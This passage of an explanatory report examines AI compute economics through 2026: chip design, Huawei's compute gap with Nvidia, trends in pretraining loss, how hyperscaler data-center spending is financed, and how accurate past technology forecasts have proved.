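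Inference chips increasingly differ from training chips. The startup Groq left out HBM and put 230 megabytes of very fast memory on the processor. This avoids the shortages of HBM and advanced packaging, but a 70-billion-weight model needs about 300 such chips even at 8 bits per weight. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hire its leaders in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Another startup, Etched, is designing a chip that runs only transformers. It could be very efficient, but it would lose most of its value if researchers moved to a different model architecture.

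### More chips and more power in China

Export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, but electricity is plentiful there, so Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. According to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*, one Huawei system connects 384 AI chips in 16 racks through 6,912 optical modules, or 18 for every chip. Nvidia connects 72 GPUs within a single rack, mostly with copper.

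Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, needed 170 megawatts of IT power to provide the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026.

| Site | H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Huawei, Horinger | 476 |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | 789 |
| OpenAI, Abilene | 1,237 |

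Horinger needs about 1.7 times as much power as New Carlisle and 2.6 times as much as Abilene for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion, which is the same $38 billion per gigawatt as an American site, so the estimate is probably a poor guide to what Huawei's chips cost to make.

Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI. At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei would need about 2.4 GW to match Colossus 2. China can supply that much power, but Huawei can't make enough chips.

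In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Meanwhile, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. Together, these changes would reduce Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced from roughly 200-fold to 100-fold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. Huawei plans to stack processor circuits vertically to fit more transistors on a chip without better factories, but its first AI chip of this kind is not due until 2030.

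Scarcity has given Chinese developers a reason to work on software for Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that these chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others. If enough people use the chips, they could eventually fix the bugs that put developers off, and Chinese researchers would then favor ideas that suit Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's.

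### How far software can replace hardware

A public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware provides the cleanest measurement of software progress. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 separate improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each 1 percent gain cost about $2,500 in human labor. At that rate, the 33-fold gain would have cost roughly $900,000.

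A 1 percent saving is worth far more to a large developer. It would come to $500 million on the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on computing in 2026. But contestants can tune everything to one tiny model, so many of their tricks may help a large model less.

For large models, the best evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct next token. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models on its own computer code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026 scored about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47 percent for the correct token, up from 37 percent for GPT-3.5.

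METR's analysts found that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research. It doesn't separate the effects of long-term research from those of investment. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then applied the delayed research and unused computing power from that period all at once.

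A rough calculation makes this plausible. A scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 has loss falling in proportion to computation to the power −0.05. Going from 0.90, about where OpenAI's models stood in 2024 and 2025, to 0.76 would then take

(0.90 ÷ 0.76)²⁰ ≈ 30 times as much computation

At the usual fivefold growth a year, developers add that much in about two years. Hardware alone could therefore explain most of the fall, although the law came from ordinary text and may not fit computer code. If there is a minimum loss that no model can beat, the true figure could be much higher, leaving more for software to explain. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

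Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports his comparison of three OpenAI models with almost the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general ability, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored only 137.

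Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this effect in models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ability still rose about half as fast (35 to 75 percent) as among the best open models overall. But much of this progress also needs hardware. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt each task many times, and reasoning models such as o1 write long working notes before they answer. These methods reduce the computation needed for pretraining but use more later.

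Better methods greatly reduced the computing Anthropic needed to train each model, but the company found other uses for far more chips than before. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

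Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than 8-bit computing capacity. The index behind this finding rates hardware, including memory and the links between chips, rather than software. The extra growth came largely from chips spending less time waiting for data, and it depends on memory that is in short supply.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that demand from agents will outgrow the supply of computing even if software improves. Prices for the most capable models would then rise, and ordinary users would move to smaller ones. They might not lose much for long, because small models are improving fast enough to match today's best models fairly soon.

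## 2024–2026: Paying for the build-out

Someone has to pay for AI data centers years before customers have paid for their use, however strong demand is. Until 2025 the hyperscalers mostly paid out of their own profits. In 2026 they began to spend more than their businesses brought in, so they now also depend on lenders and new shareholders.

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, do most of the spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their capital expenditure at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier. That quarter's spending equaled 84 percent of their total for 2024.

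| Year | Capital expenditure | Compared with US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | 0.9% |
| 2025 | over $400 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| 2027 (analysts' consensus) | $1,040 billion | 3.1% |

The 2025 figure comes from the IEA and covers the largest technology companies. The 2027 figure comes from the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The percentages assume US output of about $32 trillion in 2026. They show only relative size, because the companies spend some of the money abroad and on imported chips.

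None of the four has given a total for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Oracle, SpaceX and two smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, add roughly $240 billion to the 2026 total, based on figures in *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times its 2026 budget, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*.

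Not all of this money adds AI capacity. Amazon's budget also covers robots and satellites, and much of the increase pays for more expensive memory.

### From profits to borrowing

In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle took in $542.9 billion from operations and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, according to Financial Express's *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. In the latest quarter, only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

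They raise the rest in several ways, the largest of which is borrowing. CNA's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that AI companies had issued over $500 billion of debt in 2026 by the start of December. Hyperscalers issued $279 billion of that, more than 2.5 times their total for all of 2025.

A company can also lease chips and data centers instead of buying them. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo is buying chips and servers and leasing them to SpaceX for about $40 billion in total payments. Meta is contributing only 20 percent of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Leasing postpones the cost, but the tenant usually still owes the rent if demand is lower than expected.

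Suppliers provide some of the money too. According to *The Pump Before the Dump* (josiahwaters, 2026), a very bearish newsletter essay, Nvidia now gives its more creditworthy customers between 90 days and a year to pay. It has also promised up to $32 billion of support to neoclouds, which are young companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips.

Finally, companies sell new shares. They never have to repay this money, but each existing share earns a smaller part of the profits. Alphabet's offerings in 2026 grew to $84.75 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). Meta plans to raise $97.5 billion, including $60 billion from shares it would sell gradually from 2027, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*.

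The IEA concluded in April that data centers had become too expensive for companies to fund alone, so the pace of construction would depend on how much investors expect AI to earn, as well as on interest rates and the state of the economy. A fall in the markets can therefore delay a data center that already has chips, power and customers.

### What a gigawatt must earn

How much revenue would justify this spending? Suppose 1 GW of data center costs $50 billion. That is the low end of Nvidia's estimate, and probably more realistic at late-2026 memory prices than Epoch AI's $38 billion. If investors want a return of *r* a year and the site lasts *n* years, it has to pay them

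yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

With a 10 percent return and a five-year life, this is

$50 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $13.2 billion

If the site lasts only three years, the payment rises to $20.1 billion. Running at full power all year adds only about $0.6 billion for electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $70).

But the building keeps its value longer than the chips do. Alphabet says 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and network equipment, which have useful lives of about six years. The other 35 percent goes to data centers, whose parts last seven to 40 years. If $32.5 billion of the $50 billion buys equipment and $17.5 billion buys buildings that last 20 years, the yearly payment is much lower.

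| Assumptions | Payment to investors | With electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 5 years | $13.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Everything lasts 3 years | $20.1 billion | $20.7 billion |
| Equipment 5 years, buildings 20 | $10.6 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Equipment 3 years, buildings 20 | $15.1 billion | $15.7 billion |
| Equipment 5 years, buildings 20, 17.5% return | $13.5 billion | $14.1 billion |

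The last row uses the yield on some of CoreWeave's bonds in December 2026. Even that rate raises the required revenue by less than shortening the equipment's life from five years to three does. None of the rows includes staff, maintenance or taxes.

### Current revenue

About 75 percent of the hyperscalers' 2026 capital expenditure is for AI, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft. For the four largest companies, that is roughly $550 billion, enough to build 11 GW at $50 billion per gigawatt. Each gigawatt has to bring in $11.2 billion of extra revenue a year, so the 2026 spending alone requires about $123 billion a year, or $173 billion if the equipment lasts three years.

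Revenue is growing at about that pace. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's AWS took in $46 billion, up 39 percent, and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, up 48 percent. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* puts Google Cloud at $30.7 billion, more than double its revenue a year earlier. Together the three took in about $39 billion more than a year earlier, an increase of about $157 billion at an annual rate.

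The comparison is generous to the companies because much of the new revenue pays for ordinary cloud services, staff and software. But it is also too strict, because most of the data centers that earned this money opened before the 2026 spending, and the AI part of the 2025 spending needs only about $67 billion a year on the same assumptions. The spending will be harder to cover later, since $1,040 billion of it in 2027 would require another $175 billion a year.

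Some of the cloud companies' revenue comes from AI developers that still spend more than they earn. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter. Together, that would pay for about 8 GW. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion and Anthropic's about $9 billion, so the two had to triple their combined revenue in a year to cover $90 billion. That is possible, since the IEA notes that the major model providers reported a fivefold increase in revenue over the year to April 2026, but their investors have to cover any shortfall.

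### The case that money will run short

Companies have promised to keep spending even if revenue disappoints. The five largest builders have over $3 trillion of commitments for leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to الاقتصادية's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates the hyperscalers' spending will exceed their operating cash by about $163 billion in 2027.

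Their profits may also look better than they are. A company deducts the price of a server from its profit gradually, over the server's expected life. Over six years, $32.5 billion of equipment reduces yearly profit by $5.4 billion. If the equipment is obsolete after three years, the true cost is $10.8 billion a year, and the company has to report the part it hasn't yet deducted as a loss later.

Circular deals make demand harder to judge. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. In a mild case, Nvidia is investing $3 billion in Meta, which had agreed to buy about $50 billion of Nvidia's products, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026). Links to Anthropic matter more. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with chips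 and guarantees some of its leases. Amazon sells Anthropic computing and owns part of it. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the second quarter, mainly from that stake, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Amazon would lose a customer and a large paper profit at the same time.

Investors have become more cautious since October. They measure a bond's risk by its spread, the extra interest it pays over a safe government bond. CNA reports how far typical spreads widened in the three months to early December:

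- 0.15 percentage points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft
- 1.18 points for data center projects
- 1.78 points for Oracle, whose debt is large compared with its cash flow
- 5.57 points for CoreWeave's unsecured bonds

Physical delays contribute to financial problems. In November, S&P downgraded the debt of a Chicago data center after late power lines pushed its opening into 2028.

Lenders also want borrowers to put in more of their own money. According to josiahwaters, lenders who advanced 80 percent of the value of AI chips in the summer now prefer to advance only 50 to 60 percent. A neocloud with $1 billion of cash could have bought $5 billion of chips on the old terms, but only $2 to $2.5 billion on the new ones. CoreWeave, however, expects its next chip-backed loan to cover over 90 percent of the spending it finances, at 7 to 7.5 percent interest.

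The Information warned in March that the war in Iran could make all of this worse. Higher oil prices raise inflation, which tends to raise interest rates, and a long war adds to government borrowing.

The war also threatened investment from the Gulf. Investors there have reportedly promised about $300 billion for AI, and the region's state funds hold over $5 trillion. But most of their income comes from oil, and pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz could carry only a fraction of what used to pass through it. Epoch AI considered losing Gulf money a bigger risk to AI than losing Gulf data centers, but not a critical one, because the region invests only tens of billions of dollars in AI a year, a small part of what the hyperscalers spend.

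Gulf money matters more to AI developers that have no other profitable business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked 2025 memo that the Middle East could easily supply $100 billion or more. SpaceX and Anthropic have sold shares to the public since the war began, so other investors could evidently replace at least some of the Gulf money. OpenAI has had more difficulty raising funds. By mid-November it had raised about $15 billion of the $30 billion it wanted, according to an essay by josiahwaters, which does not link the shortfall to the Gulf.

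### The case that demand will pay for it

Customers are still buying nearly all the capacity that cloud companies can install. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as Amazon added capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has $578 billion of unfilled orders, over three years of revenue at its current rate. Those orders will become revenue only if customers can pay, and some of the customers are AI developers that still need to raise money.

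Business customers seem committed as well. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budgets. Investors were less confident in November, when 52 percent of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months.

Rental prices are better evidence than either survey. New contracts for an H100 cost up to $2.40 an hour in March 2026, and a price index based on actual trades had it at $3.19 in late November. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, so a higher price for a design from 2022 suggests that five or six years is a reasonable life for them, at least while computing is scarce. A 1 GW site can power about 590,000 H100s, which at that price would earn

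590,000 × 8,760 hours × $3.19 ≈ $16 billion a year

if customers rented all of them all the time. That is well above the $11.2 billion in the table, which is for a new and more expensive site.

Prices slipped in November, however. The H100 index was down 4.2 percent in a month, and SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. josiahwaters takes this as the beginning of a glut. At about 2.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt runs some 420,000 chips. If customers rent them 70 percent of the time, each has to bring in about $4.35 per rented hour for the total to reach $11.2 billion a year. SpaceX's new price is more than twice that, while the cheapest B200 on the market rents for slightly less, at $4.11. Prices could therefore fall a long way before most new sites lost money, though large customers on long contracts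 usually pay less than small ones.

Companies can also get more revenue from the chips they own. St. Amant and colleagues examined an hour of peak traffic on Microsoft's AI service and found that sending requests of different lengths to separate groups of chips roughly halved the number of chips needed. When short and long requests share chips, the long ones take up memory and delay the others. Meta expects to make its AI agent, Muse, over ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Such savings improve profits as long as competition doesn't force companies to pass them all on to customers.

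So far, lack of money has limited the weaker companies much more than the stronger ones. When Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. A neocloud that can't borrow has to cancel orders, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell those chips to a hyperscaler instead, so the world's computing capacity grows just as fast. A shortage of money would slow that growth only if the largest buyers also cut back. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks they might, and he says the spending race could peak in 2026.

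### Railways and fiber-optic cable

In *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, Parekh (2026) compares AI with earlier infrastructure booms by peak spending as a share of US output: 2.2 percent for railroads, 0.5 percent for electrification, 1.1 percent for the internet and telecom boom, and 3.6 percent for AI. The AI figure must include spending beyond that of the four largest companies, which equals about 2.3 percent of output in 2026.

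American railroad companies roughly tripled the length of the country's track between 1870 and 1890, largely with borrowed money. In 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it couldn't sell enough bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway, and a financial panic followed. The railway finished its line ten years later. After another panic in 1893, companies with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Shareholders and bondholders lost heavily, but the trains mostly kept running under new owners.

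In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, partly because of a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers financed their own customers, and by 2000 Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing. Many of those customers failed, and Lucent's shares lost nearly all their value. Global Crossing and WorldCom, which owned huge networks, went bankrupt in 2002. Most of the new fiber was still unused, but fiber lasts for decades, and later owners bought it cheaply and used it for video and cloud computing.

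An AI bust would leave less behind than the telecom bust did. If demand took five years to catch up, unused fiber would still work as well as when it was laid, while most of the chips would be close to obsolete. By Alphabet's figures, about a third of the spending goes to things that last longer, such as buildings and power equipment. A glut would also end sooner, because companies that stopped buying chips would lose most of their computing capacity within about six years.

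The other big difference is that the largest AI builders still earn enough from their businesses to cover nearly all of their spending, whereas many telecom companies of the 1990s had little profit to fall back on. The largest builders could survive a bust that ruined the neoclouds, though their shareholders would still lose a great deal. Alphabet lost about $500 billion of market value on October 29, the day after it reported its results.

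### What the money would have paid for

The clearest losers so far are the hyperscalers' own shareholders. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $13.6 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. Investors could have put the roughly $68 billion difference into other companies, so some investment elsewhere has probably gone unfunded, although nobody can trace which investments those were.

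AI's effect on everyone else's borrowing costs is harder to determine. US companies normally sell around $2 trillion of bonds a year, so the hyperscalers' $279 billion is large enough to matter. If that borrowing were pushing up interest rates generally, companies with no connection to AI would also pay more. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 4.93 percent in late November, which fits that explanation, but inflation and government deficits could explain it equally well. Spreads have recently risen mostly for the riskier AI borrowers, which suggests that lenders are mainly worried about repayment and still have money to lend.

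## How far ahead technology can be forecast

Whether lenders to AI data centers get their money back depends on how much people will pay for computing years from now. Power lines and chip factories also take so long to build that someone has to predict demand before construction starts. Researchers have tested the accuracy of such predictions by comparing more than a thousand old forecasts with what happened.

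### How old forecasts scored

In a study for the US Defense Department, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked about 300 forecasts of the year in which a technological event would happen (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, 2013). They counted a forecast as correct if its error was at most 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event predicted ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late. According to Kott and Perconti (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018), between 38 and 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14 percent of longer ones were.

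Fye and colleagues examined nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked had a significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at naming events that eventually happened, while numerical methods predicted dates better. Events happened earlier than forecast as often as later, so no simple correction, such as doubling every estimate, would have helped.

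In 2012, Carie Mullins led a study that took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found enough evidence to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than random guesses.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then checked 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft. Under the same 30 percent rule, 35 percent were correct. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, with 48 percent correct, while only 16 percent of those based on expert opinion were correct. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, so the low score may reflect that report more than experts in general.

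Accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead in this sample. It was 34 percent at ten years and 36 percent beyond twenty. The longer forecasts may still be less precise, because the 30 percent rule allows an error of up to nine years either way on a 30-year forecast.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. A panel judged that fewer than half of these forecasts were good and timely, but that about 80 percent of those on computers and communication were. Albright attributes the higher rate to steady trends in the cost and performance of computers that were already under way in 1967.

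Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher score for military technology. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to rate each one from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armor averaged 0.65.

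| Study | Forecasts checked | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 300, on technology | Event within 30% of forecast length | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, all of 10 years or more | Same | 35% |
| Albright | 100, from 1967 for 2000 | Panel's judgment | under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s for 2020 | Technology exists by 2020 | 76% |

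Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes from how the forecasts were tested. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any country had a tested system, had one on sale or was using one experimentally. A weapon forecast for 2020 that appeared in 2001 would count as correct. Kott and Perconti also left out important technologies that nobody had predicted. Their test suits an army deciding what to research. It is less useful to a power company, which needs to know how many 1 GW data centers there will be, because a single working one would pass the test.

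### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's 2018 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, concluded that we can learn little from such studies. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he notes that many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but included no standard for how accurate they had to be.

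Few forecasters stated how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done badly if they were 90 percent sure of each, but very well if they were 50 percent sure. Most forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check the results.

Precise forecasts can also be too easy to be a good test of forecasting skill. In 1980, a US government report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was good, but simply extending the growth rate of the time, a little under 2 percent a year, would have given about 6.5 billion. A fair test compares a forecast with a simple method like that. Muehlhauser found few studies that allow the comparison, and he doesn't trust the "random guesses" that Fye and Mullins used instead.

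The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics and recording their probabilities. He has said their accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts five years ahead. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected from that description.

### How errors grow with time

A numerical trend can at least show how wrong it is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

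log cost this year = log cost last year + trend + random shock

Each year's shock has a standard deviation of σ. The shocks are permanent, so a forecast has to allow for all the shocks between now and the target year. After τ years their combined variance is σ²τ.

The forecaster also has to estimate the trend. If they average *m* yearly changes, the estimate has a variance of σ²/*m*. The same mistake applies to every future year, so it adds σ²τ²/*m* to the variance of the forecast. Together,

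error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Solar panels have a σ of 0.15, which means that the price typically ends a year about 15 percent above or below its trend. With ten yearly changes to estimate the trend, the variance is

five years ahead: 0.0225 × (5 + 2.5) ≈ 0.17

twenty years ahead: 0.0225 × (20 + 40) = 1.35

The square roots are 0.41 and 1.16. Since these are logarithms, one standard deviation is a factor of *e*^0.41, or about 1.5, at five years and *e*^1.16, or about 3.2, at twenty. If the forecast price in twenty years is $10, the actual price has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between $3 and $32.

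Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by pretending to stand at various points in the past. They made about 6,400 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only five yearly changes. Errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years, and Farmer and Lafond derived a second formula that allows for this. For the solar example, the two give these factors:

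| Years ahead | Simple formula | Allowing for runs of good and bad years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Transistor prices were even noisier, with a σ of 0.24, but they also fell much faster, by 39 percent a year. The faster fall makes it easier to predict when transistors will reach a given price. With the simple formula, the error in a twenty-year forecast equals about 12 years of progress in solar panels but less than four in transistors. This may help explain why forecasts about computers scored so well in Albright's study.

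The method has done reasonably well on solar panels since then. Starting from the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt, its central forecast for 2030 was about 15 cents. Panels were already selling for around 10 cents in 2024, so the price fell faster than the central forecast but stayed within the range that the second formula allows.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster can't know in advance which technologies to leave out. Their method predicts the cost of one unit, but electricity demand and the number of chips depend on how many units people buy.

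The formula's biggest weakness is that it assumes one constant trend. Farmer and Lafond's data include several technologies whose trends changed, so their measured errors reflect some breaks, and they argue that breaks are not common or large enough to make forecasting useless. But the formula can't predict when the next break will come. Suppose the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year for two years, then 1.5-fold a year for the next eight. A ten-year forecast based on the first rate would be too high by a factor of about 60.

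### How economic and social change breaks a trend

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the computation used to train AI was doubling every 3.4 months, but this trend ended soon afterward because budgets and chip supplies could not keep up. Trends in chips depend on many things besides engineering, and most of them do not change at a steady rate.

A war can cut off a supply within days, as the war in Iran cut off Qatari helium. A war also makes people change their habits. A 2002 review of American energy forecasts, cited by New Space Economy, found that forecasters from 1950 to 1980 often missed such responses, including the efficiency gains that followed the 1970s oil embargoes.

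Higher interest rates raise the yearly cost of a data center's long-lived parts more than that of its short-lived ones. If investors want a return of 10 percent instead of 5, the yearly payment rises by 46 percent on a building that lasts 20 years, but by only 14 percent on chips that last five. A rise in rates can therefore stop the construction of new power plants and buildings while companies keep buying chips. Forecasters who treat all of the hardware as one trend will miss this.

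New uses can raise demand just as suddenly, as AI servers did soon after Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection of flat electricity use.

Elections and public opposition can change the rules for building. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, predicted in 2025 that local opposition to data centers would sway some elections in 2026. The State of AI Report (2026) rated this prediction partly right, because critics of data centers had won primaries but the November results were not yet in. Local voters then backed limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who followed the subject closely could see the conflict coming a year ahead, but a forecaster in 2016 would have had little reason to include it.

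Mullins found that 18 percent of long-term forecasts about economics were correct, compared with 37 percent of those about technology. The economic forecasts used weaker methods on average, which may explain part of the difference. Several of the forecasts she checked were about the Soviet Union or Yugoslavia, which no longer existed by the target date.

These changes also tend to happen together. A war can raise both fuel prices and interest rates, and higher electricity bills may then turn voters against data centers. A forecaster who treats these risks as independent will expect some of the forecast errors to cancel out, when they are more likely to add up.

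### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, and this can make an accurate warning look wrong. Suppose the United States will be 20 GW short of power for data centers if nobody acts, and that suppliers build enough capacity to cover three-quarters of any shortage a trusted forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces a 20 GW shortage, suppliers build 15 GW, and the actual shortage is 5 GW. Someone scoring the forecast later would find that it was four times the actual shortage.

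The forecaster could allow for the response. The announced shortage *F* then has to equal what remains after suppliers have reacted to it:

*F* = 20 − 0.75*F*, so *F* = 20 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 11.4 GW

Suppliers who hear this figure build 8.6 GW, which leaves a shortage of exactly the 11.4 GW forecast. This accurate forecast leads to a shortage more than twice as large as the inaccurate one would have.

In *Better Forecasts*, the forecasting consultant Vanston argues that the best forecasts often don't come true because decision makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. Forecasters can use this argument to excuse any false alarm. They can avoid this by saying in advance what will happen if nobody responds and what will happen if people do, as the EPA did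 in its 2007 electricity study.

Suppliers can also respond too strongly and cause a glut, as memory makers have done. After a glut, they may distrust even a correct forecast of high demand.

A forecast can also be self-fulfilling. If investors expect AI to need far more computing, they pay for new data centers, which give AI companies the capacity to build products that use the extra computing. If investors expect a bust, they stop lending, and companies that depend on loans may fail even though their customers still want computing.

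### Trends that lasted for decades

Moore's law is the best argument against too much pessimism. The price of a transistor fell at a fairly steady rate for decades, through oil shocks, recessions and the end of the Cold War. Farmer and Lafond found more general evidence that trends last. Their forecasts improved as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 years they could test properly. If trends changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

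Alexander Kott writes in War on the Rocks that a combined measure of the performance of direct-fire weapons has grown fairly regularly for 700 years. A trend that looks smooth over seven centuries can still be off by decades at any one point, so it is of limited use for planning a factory.

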